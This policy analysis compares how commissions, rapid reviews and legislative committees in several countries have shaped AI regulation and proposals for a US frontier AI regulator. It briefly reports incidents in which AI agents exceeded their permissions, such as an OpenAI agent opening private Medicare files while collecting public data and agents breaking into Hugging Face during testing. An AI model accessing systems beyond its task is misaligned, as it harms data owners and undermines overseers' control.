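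The Senate also added a contested provision that would make developers pay the owners of protected content they use to train AI, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The jurists had proposed a copyright exemption for researchers, journalists, museums and libraries, but no general duty to pay. Legislators who support the regulatory scheme may still object to the payments, so a majority could be harder to find.

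The Chamber received the bill in March 2025 and has not voted on it. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported in June that the Chamber's president had postponed the vote because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first. A month later, the vote was postponed again until after the October elections. According to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026), this left companies in a regulatory vacuum while also having to meet strict demands from the Superior Electoral Court, an existing body with a narrow remit.

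On 5 November, the deputy responsible for the bill had still not filed his opinion, and the Chamber had set no date for a vote. The Rio Times counts about 40 related bills attached to this one. If the Chamber changes anything, the bill goes back to the Senate, so the Chamber's president wants an agreement in advance.

Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if Brazil had enacted the bill that same day, those provisions would not have applied until November 2028. That is almost seven years after Pacheco appointed the jurists, who took only ten months to do their work.

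### California's working group and SB 53

California's group finished about as quickly as Brazil's, and a law followed within four months. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier safety bill, in September 2024, he asked three academic leaders to help the state find a better approach. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

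None of the three worked for the governor, but Li had publicly criticised SB 1047 the month before he vetoed it, and she had co-founded an AI company. The governor could reasonably want a leading AI scientist, but the bill's supporters had some reason to expect a report closer to his position than to theirs.

The group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments for about three weeks and finished in June. It relied on published research and on the history of other industries. Tobacco companies, for instance, had withheld evidence of harm, which supported the case for making AI developers disclose what they know. The group could not demand internal documents from developers, so it had to make that case largely by analogy.

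Its report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, independent assessment of models and a system for reporting incidents. It also discussed how to decide which developers a law should cover. It did not endorse any particular bill, propose a new regulator or recommend a replacement for the Board of Frontier Models, which SB 1047 would have created.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, had already introduced its successor, SB 53, in January 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added disclosure duties that drew on the group's report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

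The bill changed in two important ways between July and September.

- The July version sent reports of serious safety incidents to the attorney general. The final version sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares the state for events such as earthquakes and wildfires.
- The July version required annual independent audits from 2030. The final version only makes large developers disclose how they use outside assessors.

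The first change settled a structural question that the working group had left open, and the second weakened one of its main recommendations. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to review each year which developers and models the law should cover. Three existing offices therefore share the work, and the law gives none of them the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

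How much credit the group deserves for the law is unclear, because Wiener had a bill ready and Newsom needed to show that his veto had not ended the effort. The group's main contribution may have been political, since Newsom would have found it awkward to reject duties that his own experts had recommended. Brazil's jurists had no comparable influence over the Chamber of Deputies, which had not appointed them.

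### Sweden's inquiry into who should enforce EU law

Sweden routinely uses temporary inquiries in making law. The government writes a directive setting the terms of reference and appoints either a committee or a single investigator with a small staff. The inquiry publishes a report, usually with draft legislation. The government then sends the report to agencies, local authorities and interest groups for comment, a stage called *remiss* that often takes about three months. Government agencies that receive the report have to reply, and anyone else may. A ministry prepares the bill after this stage, and a panel of senior judges reviews many important drafts before they reach parliament.

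This system suits questions of regulatory structure because agencies that would gain or lose work must state their positions in writing, where others can read and answer them. In many countries, they could make the same arguments privately to a minister. But the inquiry is not very independent of the government, which chooses the investigator and can change the directive while the work is under way.

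The Swedish government appointed an investigator in autumn 2024 to adapt national law to the EU's AI Act. The EU had already decided what companies must do, but Sweden still had to decide which authorities would supervise them, how to apply the penalties and who would run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision.

EU law had also settled part of the first question. Under the AI Act, the authorities that already check products such as machinery and medical devices normally check the AI in them too, and financial supervisors normally oversee banks' use of AI. Each country must assign oversight of police use of high-risk systems to its data protection authority or another body that meets the same standard of independence. The European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so the inquiry had little to decide about frontier companies.

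The investigator reported about a year later and proposed dividing supervision among existing agencies. The Swedish Post and Telecom Authority would coordinate them and serve as the national point of contact. The proposal resembled the third step of the method described earlier, mapping functions to existing bodies. The report also contained a draft act, which the government sent out for comment.

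Of the five bodies, Sweden's inquiry gave the clearest answer about who should regulate. It also had the easiest question, because it did not have to decide whether companies should assess risks or how large the fines could be. A commission that has to decide both companies' duties and who enforces them will probably need more than a year, or it will have to treat one of the two less thoroughly.

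### Britain's healthcare commission

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices in Britain, including software that counts as a medical device. On 26 September 2025 it launched a commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission had no statutory powers. Alastair Denniston, an eye doctor and professor of regulatory science, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was his deputy.

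The commission first met on 15 October and planned to meet monthly until May, according to MHRA's *Summary minutes*. It kept roughly to that pace and held its sixth meeting on 20 March 2026. According to MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, the chair at that point expected to publish in early summer, but the report came out on 10 September.

Medical Device Network's *MHRA establishes commission to advance AI deployment across the NHS* reported at the launch that the commission would include experts from Microsoft and Google. None of the 12 core members listed in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* worked for either company. Most were doctors, academics or heads of health organisations. Technology companies contributed through one of the four working groups.

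At its December meeting, the commission considered a paper on future AI systems that might match human health professionals in many areas of work. Members agreed that regulation should prepare for such systems now, according to the MHRA's *Summary minutes*.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare ran a formal call for evidence from December to 2 February and received 761 responses. Most professionals, healthcare providers and companies thought the existing rules needed significant reform but not a complete overhaul. Patients and the public were evenly divided between significant reform (34%) and an overhaul (35%), according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that 73% of respondents did not think the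 current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these percentages don't measure national opinion.

To correct for this, the commission also used a nationally representative Ipsos poll and workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where 78 members of the public discussed the issues. In total it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The Health Foundation, a charity, was the research partner. Its chief executive was also a member of the commission, so she helped judge evidence that her own organisation had produced.

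### What the healthcare commission recommended

The commission concluded that approving a medical AI product once, before sale, isn't enough, because updates can change the product and its performance can vary between hospitals. The Law Commissions had reached a similar conclusion about self-driving vehicles. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* divides the commission's 44 recommendations into 23 on regulation over a product's life, 11 on responsibilities across the health system and 10 on trust and transparency.

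- New models could receive a staged authorisation. Selected hospitals would use them under close supervision, and the MHRA would grant fuller approval once the evidence supported it.
- A manufacturer could agree in advance which changes it may make to an adaptive product. The US Food and Drug Administration already uses such plans.
- Some AI products that manufacturers now place in the lowest risk class themselves might need an outside check first.
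- Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should say who is responsible for each safety measure, so that frontline staff don't end up with all of it.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the rules.

These recommendations mostly concern what companies, hospitals and the regulator should do. They spread responsibility among more organisations but leave the MHRA in charge of devices, with more powers.

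The government proposed the largest change to the structure. On 1 September, nine days before the commission reported, the MHRA announced amendments to the Health Bill. One would allow a future system in which the MHRA itself licenses medical devices, many of which now go through private assessors. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) notes that later regulations would supply the detail. The announcement did not mention the commission, although the new power would cover AI devices. Officials may have discussed the plan with the commission's members, but the timing suggests that ministers did not think they needed its report before deciding who should assess devices.

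The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The law did not change that day, and Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) lists what should happen next.

- By December 2026, the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on agreeing changes to a product in advance.
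- By spring 2027, it intends to consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it.
- By the same deadline, it has promised a detailed implementation plan, with annual progress updates to follow.

A programme board with members from regulators, health bodies and the devolved administrations will oversee the work every quarter. The commission had called for clear responsibilities, and another group will clarify which ones belong to manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators.

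The MHRA could start on some of this without new legislation. It opened a third phase of AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, with themes taken from the recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). The government has also promised legislative reform. The commission has a perfect acceptance rate, the usual measure of success, but it had achieved very little by late November on the stricter measure of provisions in force.

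### Can a regulator host its own review?

The MHRA was closely involved in the commission throughout, although it called the commission independent. It supplied the secretariat and launched the call for evidence. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, chaired the working group of government departments. One of its non-executive directors, Paul Goldsmith, attended the December meeting among the commissioners. The summary of the evidence describes Denniston and Hughes as chairing the commission "on behalf of the MHRA".

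The MHRA did not necessarily write the conclusions. Denniston and Hughes have their own reputations to protect, and Hughes, as Patient Safety Commissioner, independently oversees patient safety. Outsiders can check some of the reasoning using the published minutes and evidence. The commission also criticised the existing framework, which the official response accepted was no longer fully fit for purpose.

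But a hosted body can criticise a framework more easily than it can criticise its host. The commission was originally set up to advise the MHRA on a new framework, so it would probably have failed the earlier test of whether a hosted body could recommend that its host lose powers. By the time the commission reported, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) described it as advising the government on wider matters, including accountability and the assurance of the whole health system, but the MHRA still hosted it.

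The review's recommendation to give its host, the MHRA, more power is weak evidence for doing so if the review was unlikely to recommend anything else. The MHRA may still be the best body for the work. It already regulates devices and has staff who understand them, and a fully independent review might well have reached the same conclusion.

Hosting also let the commission borrow expertise and start within weeks, and it let the MHRA use the commission's advice on urgent problems before the final report. The official response took less than four weeks, whereas Hackitt waited about seven months for an implementation plan. Officials who had worked with the commission for a year knew what to expect. The response may also have been quick because the report contained nothing the MHRA found unwelcome.

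### Independence, speed and the choice of regulator

None of the five bodies was fully independent, and they depended on different people. The American commission was the most independent of the executive, because Congress had created it by statute, but it had the strongest ties to industry. Brazil's jurists were outside the executive branch and wrote a complete bill, though a Senate bill was limited in what it could create. In California and Sweden, the executive chose its own advisers. The British commission was the least free to question who should regulate, because it was the only one hosted by the regulator whose framework it reviewed.

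Four of the bodies reported within about a year. Speed is a poor predictor of whether a law follows. California's and Brazil's bodies took almost the same time, yet California had a law within four months of its report and Brazil still had none after nearly four years. This is probably because California's governor, who had asked for the advice, could also sign a bill, and a senator was ready to amend one, while in Brazil a second chamber with its own views had to agree.

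The answers about structure also varied a good deal.

| Body | What it said about who should oversee AI | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US commission | Proposed bodies to coordinate policy, and a task force on legal gaps | Congress made one committee optional and put technology funding in an existing agency |
| Brazil's jurists | One central authority, which the executive would designate | The Senate named the data protection authority and gave industry regulators a larger role |
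| California's group | No new regulator | Legislators divided the work among three existing offices |
| Sweden's inquiry | Existing agencies, with the telecoms regulator coordinating them | The government consulted on the draft act |
| UK commission | The MHRA, with stronger powers and help from the health system | The government accepted this and proposed letting the MHRA license devices |

Later drafters therefore changed or completed the oversight structure in the United States, Brazil and California. In California and Brazil, they filled a gap the experts had left. They could do so without openly rejecting anyone's advice, which made their choice easier to overlook. A commission that wants to influence who regulates AI has to name the body and explain why the alternatives are worse.

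The bodies that recommended or received regulatory work all existed before AI regulation. Existing agencies already have budgets, staff and legal powers, and giving one of them another duty causes less dispute than creating a rival agency. This was probably sensible in Sweden and in British healthcare, where the agencies already understood the products. It is less convincing for frontier AI, where an office may have to judge dangerous capabilities that it has never tested for. California's legislators chose an emergency office to receive incident reports after a review that had not compared that office with any alternative.

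Five cases are too few to show that expert bodies always favour existing agencies. Only the Swedish inquiry had the choice of authorities as its central task, and it had to work within EU law. None of the five had both a mandate to design a regulator for frontier companies and the freedom to recommend a new one.

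## Rapid reviews and parliamentary committees on AI

A government that doesn't want to wait for a commission can ask its own officials for a rapid review, and legislators can investigate a subject themselves. Australia did both in 2026 after an AI system got into government computers, and by November ministers had promised an AI regulator. Legislators in Britain and the United States have studied AI for longer, but neither country has created such a regulator.

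### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, entered a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to collect public health data, but it also opened private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

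The slow warning caused much of the anger. OpenAI said it discovered the breach in August and emailed a general address at a government agency on 10 September. The message took several more days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC's reporting. The government was at fault for those last few days of the delay, and OpenAI for the rest.

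Until then, the Australian government had resisted a law on AI. In November 2024, after an eight-month inquiry, a Senate select committee recommended a law that would classify general-purpose models as high-risk, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 instead dropped the mandatory guardrails that ministers had proposed earlier and created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports. In its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), the government still promised only "ongoing review and adaptation of laws" and other measures to keep people safe.

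Ministers changed their minds within two months of hearing about the breach. The breach probably wasn't the only reason, because the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for regulation in the same weeks. But the Senate committee had been asking for an AI law for almost two years without success.

### Did the rapid review recommend the regulator?

The government assigned the rapid review to its own agencies. On 10 November it released their 18 recommendations and said it had accepted them all and begun implementing them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It announced the AI safety regulator on the same day, but this was probably a separate decision rather than one of the 18 recommendations.

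The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the recommendations under a title about the government's own arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident, a much narrower subject than who should regulate AI companies. On the law, the review mostly asked the government to consider options, including compulsory incident reporting within a fixed time and a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays The Guardian, attributes the proposal for a regulator to Albanese rather than to the review. In a joint statement quoted by iTnews, ministers said the government "will propose" a regulator to enforce its forthcoming AI Standards legislation.

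However, iTnews itself describes the regulator as the latest measure to come out of the investigation. One recommendation concerned criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which would require someone to regulate. Officials may also have argued for a regulator in the full report, which the government has not released. Albanese suggested that it was withheld for national security reasons.

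Withholding the report makes the review's other conclusions hard to check as well. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Yet according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*, the government ordered the review after findings that security at the agency holding the records fell short of current best practice. Both could be true, since they may refer to different agencies. But government agencies assessed the government's own arrangements, presumably including how officials had handled OpenAI's email, and ministers then summarised the result.

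The Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) had provided for a Cyber Incident Review Board with an expert panel, and included a section on the board's independence. Such a board could have investigated the breach more independently, although it would not normally design a regulator.

The announcement settled only part of the regulatory structure. The government would create one new "targeted" regulator, and ministers spoke of penalties for breaking the rules rather than licences to release a model. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) notes that the government had not said how large the penalties would be. It is also unclear who would test models. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute would do it from inside the industry department, whereas HeadTopics says the regulator would. The government also appears to have left open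 who would fund the regulator and appoint its head.

### The parliamentary committee that was already sitting

Australia's parliament had set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August, before ministers knew about the breach. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese its early advice in a letter, which Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) describes. The committee called for independent experts to work inside the leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. Companies that wanted to train models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to those models.

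According to Xinhua, the committee's letter recommended a continuing parliamentary inquiry, a body much like the committee itself, to monitor AI and carry out rapid reviews of new regulation. The committee did not ask for a new regulator. As committees of politicians tend to do, it also took up an issue that had little to do with the breach, saying that the government should review copyright settings, which matter a great deal to the people whose work the companies use.

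The committee obtained evidence in public that the officials' review did not provide. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told it that staff could now stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents. The company would find it awkward to go back on that promise once a bill appears. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

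Ministers announced some similar duties four weeks later, including one to allow independent evaluation of models. They did not adopt the idea of placing experts inside companies. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced them, because the officials' review also suggested independent evaluation.

### Two British committees and two regulators

After a 14-month inquiry, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a single independent statutory body as the central contact for concerns about AI. The body would monitor harms, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also proposed making some uses of AI illegal and requiring advance approval for others. Existing British regulators can neither test a system before its release nor block it.

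The committee examined harms far more thoroughly than it examined the idea of a new regulator. It heard evidence on fake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places, and it considered whether existing regulators had enough money and technical staff. But the part of the report on a new regulator takes up about four of the 74 pages before the conclusions.

Nine weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. Like the first group of MPs, the committee wanted a bill and a new regulator. The regulator could pause risky training, prohibit a model's release and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the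 AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and the separate regulator would enforce the rules.

Separating the institute from the regulator avoids a conflict of duty. The institute depends on companies' cooperation, and they might tell its researchers less if it could also fine them. But the regulator would then need its own experts or have to rely on an organisation it doesn't control.

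The two committees therefore agree that Britain needs a new AI regulator but describe different ones. The first committee's regulator would protect people from harmful decisions by many kinds of AI, while the second's would mainly control a small number of powerful models. A government that accepted both reports would have to decide whether one body can do both jobs, which would require very different staff.

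British governments are expected to answer a committee report within two months, but ministers do not appear to have replied to the human rights committee by early December. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about AI on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" and that he wanted the G20 countries to sign an agreement on it in November 2027, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, adds that he announced a new government committee on AI. Neither the agreement nor the new committee would give Britain a regulator. Twelve days before Burnham spoke, the business committee had warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home.

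### The House task force and what its leaders did next

In the United States, a bipartisan task force of 24 House members reported in December 2024 after almost a year of consultations. Its report had 66 findings and 89 recommendations in more than 250 pages, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*. The members favoured a sectoral structure, in which the agencies that already regulate medicine, finance and other fields also handle AI in those fields. They called their report "certainly not the final word" and wanted Congress to proceed in small steps.

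Sixteen months later, the task force's leaders introduced a bill that would combine more than 20 earlier proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By the summer, both leaders were backing more centralised proposals. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would put a Commerce Department official in charge of frontier AI. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful systems.

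Models were far more capable in 2026 than when the two men wrote the report, so both had good reason to reconsider. But after a year of studying the issue together and agreeing on a sectoral approach, each now wants a different department to take the leading role. The task force had not recommended a central regulator, so it did not have to choose between those departments, and its work offers Congress little help in making that choice now.

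### A special committee in the next Congress

Several senators want Congress to create a committee on AI when it convenes on 3 January 2027. On 9 September, Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee, and Ben Ray Luján did the same two weeks later. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He promised the new committee would complement the existing ones, but did not say who would sit on it or exactly what it would cover.

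In November, John Hickenlooper made the same request to both candidates for Senate Democratic leader while withholding his endorsement. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, backed a joint committee of both chambers. He also wanted to pass bipartisan bills and strengthen the existing committees' oversight (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress also supports a joint committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), because it considers AI systems that do AI research an urgent threat.

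Existing committee chairs have reason to resist a select committee on AI, which could take jurisdiction from them. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that Zoe Lofgren, who is set to lead the House science committee, has already named AI as one of her priorities.

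Some of the objections to a new committee are practical rather than territorial. Existing committees have staff who know their subjects and are already working on AI bills, while a new committee would need months to hire people. It could also add another step for bills that already have to pass through several committees.

On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer over Van Hollen, who supported the proposal. Schumer has not said whether he supports it. On 4 December, AP reported that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

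Such a committee's powers would depend on the resolution that created it. Some select committees can only investigate, but the House gave one a larger role in June 2002. Its nine members assembled the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security from the standing committees' recommendations, and the House passed it the following month. A joint committee on the deficit in 2011 had even more power because the law guaranteed its plan a vote in both chambers, but its 12 members never agreed on one.

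A new committee wouldn't change the votes either. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, too few in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. They will also be four short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate.

### How the routes compare

| Body | Time taken | Who did the work | Access to evidence | Power to change the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
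| Australian rapid review | Under two months | Government agencies | Government records, including secret ones | None, but ministers accepted everything |
| Australian parliamentary committee | About two months to its first letter | Legislators from both sides | Hearings, with an OpenAI executive among the witnesses | None of its own |
| UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | 14 months | 12 legislators and a specialist adviser | Power to require documents and examine witnesses | None of its own |
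| US House task force | Almost a year | 24 legislators | Consultation with companies, officials and academics | None, though members could introduce bills |
| Proposed US committee | Not yet created | Legislators | Subpoenas, if Congress grants them | Depends on the resolution |

Officials are the fastest and can see secret material, but they work for the ministers who receive their advice. Legislators are freer to criticise the government, including in public, but they are less independent of voters, parties and donors. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that The Lever reviewed campaign records and found that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lofgren, had received outsized support from groups or people linked to AI. Donations don't prove that a member's views can be bought, since donors also support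 politicians who already agree with them, but a reader of the commission's advice can't easily tell which is the case.

Neither route guarantees technical expertise. The human rights committee appointed Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics, as its adviser, while other committees depend on the witnesses they invite. Legislators can also investigate companies without creating a new body. Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in January. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the many inquiries into technology companies that members have promised. Those inquiries may uncover valuable documents, but a committee investigating one company's conduct has little reason to compare regulatory structures.

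### The case for a fast decision

A careful review is of little use if the harm it is meant to prevent happens before it is finished. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that AI systems might start improving themselves without human involvement, and that signs of this might appear only after it had begun. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said cyberattackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected weakness and now take about ten hours.

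Some decisions also need little study. After the Medicare breach, it was clear without a year of hearings that AI companies should report such incidents quickly and to someone who will read the report. Public attention is another reason to hurry. The Australian Senate committee reported when there was no crisis, and ministers largely ignored its main proposal.

The usual reply is that announcing a law quickly does not mean passing it quickly. When Albanese spoke in November, his government still had to finish the AI standards, which it had promised by the end of the year. Two departments and the federal police still need to work on the criminal law proposals. HeadTopics suggests the government may even decide it doesn't need some of the new rules if companies improve voluntarily. This reply is fair, but a commission would not have produced a law by November either. A better argument is that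 ministers can impose an urgent duty, such as incident reporting, without deciding just as quickly which permanent institution should enforce it.

### The case that speed hides structural choices

When ministers announce a regulator as part of the response to a scandal, the scandal gets most of the attention. The Australian government chose a new body without publishing a comparison with the alternatives. It could have given the AI Safety Institute legal powers or extended the role of the eSafety Commissioner, who already enforces the social media ban for children under 16. The government may have had good reasons to reject both options, but it hasn't had to defend those reasons.

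The arrangement may also create a conflict of duty. If the institute is inside the industry department when it tests models, it will be part of a government that also wants AI companies to build data centres in Australia. A review that decided which body should perform each function would have had to consider whether the institute could be strict in that position.

Lieu's bill in the United States shows how haste can affect the details. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast points out. The bill might therefore not apply to the incident that prompted it. Somebody should have checked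 this before the bill was introduced, since testing a proposal on a past failure takes an afternoon.

Defenders of quick decisions can answer that long reviews leave structural choices unsettled too. California's working group took nine months and left the choice of regulator to legislators, and the House task force took longer and didn't address it. They can also point out that Australia's parliament will be able to amend the bill that creates the regulator, and that later governments can move functions that turn out to have been given to the wrong body.

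The promise to fix the structure later is the weakest part of the answer. Once a regulator has staff and a budget, moving its work is expensive, and the government may never find the time. Britain's audit regulator waited seven years for a reform that ministers then dropped. The slower alternatives, including the commission that Baird proposes, also have drawbacks. But a government in a hurry can still publish the structures it rejected and its reasons alongside the bill. Officials who compared the options should already have that material.

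## Designing an independent commission on frontier AI oversight

Companies, academics and legislators in the United States published at least five designs for a frontier AI regulator between June and September 2026. A commission could compare these designs, and two proposals call for creating one.

### Two proposals for a commission

In June 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and colleagues from both parties introduced the *National AI Commission Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would have created a 20-member commission in the legislative branch, with each party filling half the seats. The president would have appointed eight members, four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders. Members would have needed a background in AI, civil society, industry or government, and none of these groups could have held a majority.

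The bill required the commission to review how agencies shared the oversight of AI, whether they had the capacity for it and whether their approaches matched. The commission then had to recommend any new structures and consider whether a new structure could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. An interim report was due six months after the last member's appointment, a final report six months later and a follow-up a year after that.

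The commission's powers didn't match this remit. It couldn't issue subpoenas, so if a company refused to hand over documents, the commission could only notify congressional committees and investigators. The bill had no conflict-of-interest rule and didn't require draft legislation.

LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists 11 sponsors from both parties but no action after the House referred the bill to its science committee. If Congress had passed it on the day Lieu introduced it, the final report would have been due by August 2024 and the follow-up by August 2025. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, legislators would already have had a comparison of oversight structures, although it would have been ageing.

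The other proposal comes from an October 2026 article by Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary. She wants the commission to include the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, public interest groups, companies and independent experts. She proposes four questions for it to answer.

1. What is the federal government's role, and what capabilities does it have or urgently need?
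2. What are the responsibilities of companies that develop or deploy AI, and how should the government enforce them?
3. How should developers, agencies and allied countries share information about risks?
4. Which global alliances are most urgent? She includes agreements with China.

A commission could answer all four questions without saying whether one agency or several should regulate, or who should appoint the head of a regulator. Baird asks elsewhere in the article how government should organise itself, and a statute should make that one of the commission's formal questions.

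She supports the six-month deadline with the example of a task force convened in 2002 by the Markle Foundation, which she used to run. Within six months it produced a plan for sharing intelligence, and agencies began following the plan before the 9/11 Commission reported. The example is good evidence for a short deadline when agencies can act under existing powers, but it is less helpful for a new regulator, which needs an Act of Congress.

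Baird's timetable has also slipped. She wanted Congress to be ready to legislate by spring. A commission that started work when she wrote could have reported in April 2027, but one that the new Congress creates in January can't report before July.

The closest later bill concerns AI's effect on the economy and jobs. Senators Warner and Rounds introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026) in March, and Jay Obernolte sponsored a House version in April, according to Ripon Advance's *New AI commission would be established under Obernolte’s bill*. The commission would have ten voting members: four members of Congress, one appointed by each of the four party leaders, and six outside experts.

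The 2026 bill has several provisions that Lieu's 2023 bill lacked. Nobody with a personal or financial interest in the commission's duties could serve on it. The two co-chairs, one from each party, could issue subpoenas together. A drafter could combine the 2023 bill's questions with the 2026 bill's powers.

### Five designs for the regulator

The FRONTIER Act's licensed private verifiers would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A verifier could see its client's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

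The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Under Secretary could narrow the law by raising the computing threshold at which it applies, but could not lower the threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to amend the statute to cover them.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that regulates American brokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Review would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States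 once the process had proved effective, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers a public agency. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he sketches a commission of perhaps five members that could investigate companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether companies should fund it.

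Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence with much more power. Developers would submit plans before building an advanced model and need final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of advanced models would stop until the department had written its rules. Their bill would also ban superintelligence and systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. A commission would have to ask whether models already on sale fit that description.

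OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, the existing testing centre in the Commerce Department, test the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but have no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI would be one of the main companies under this regime, so a commission should treat the proposal as evidence from an interested party.

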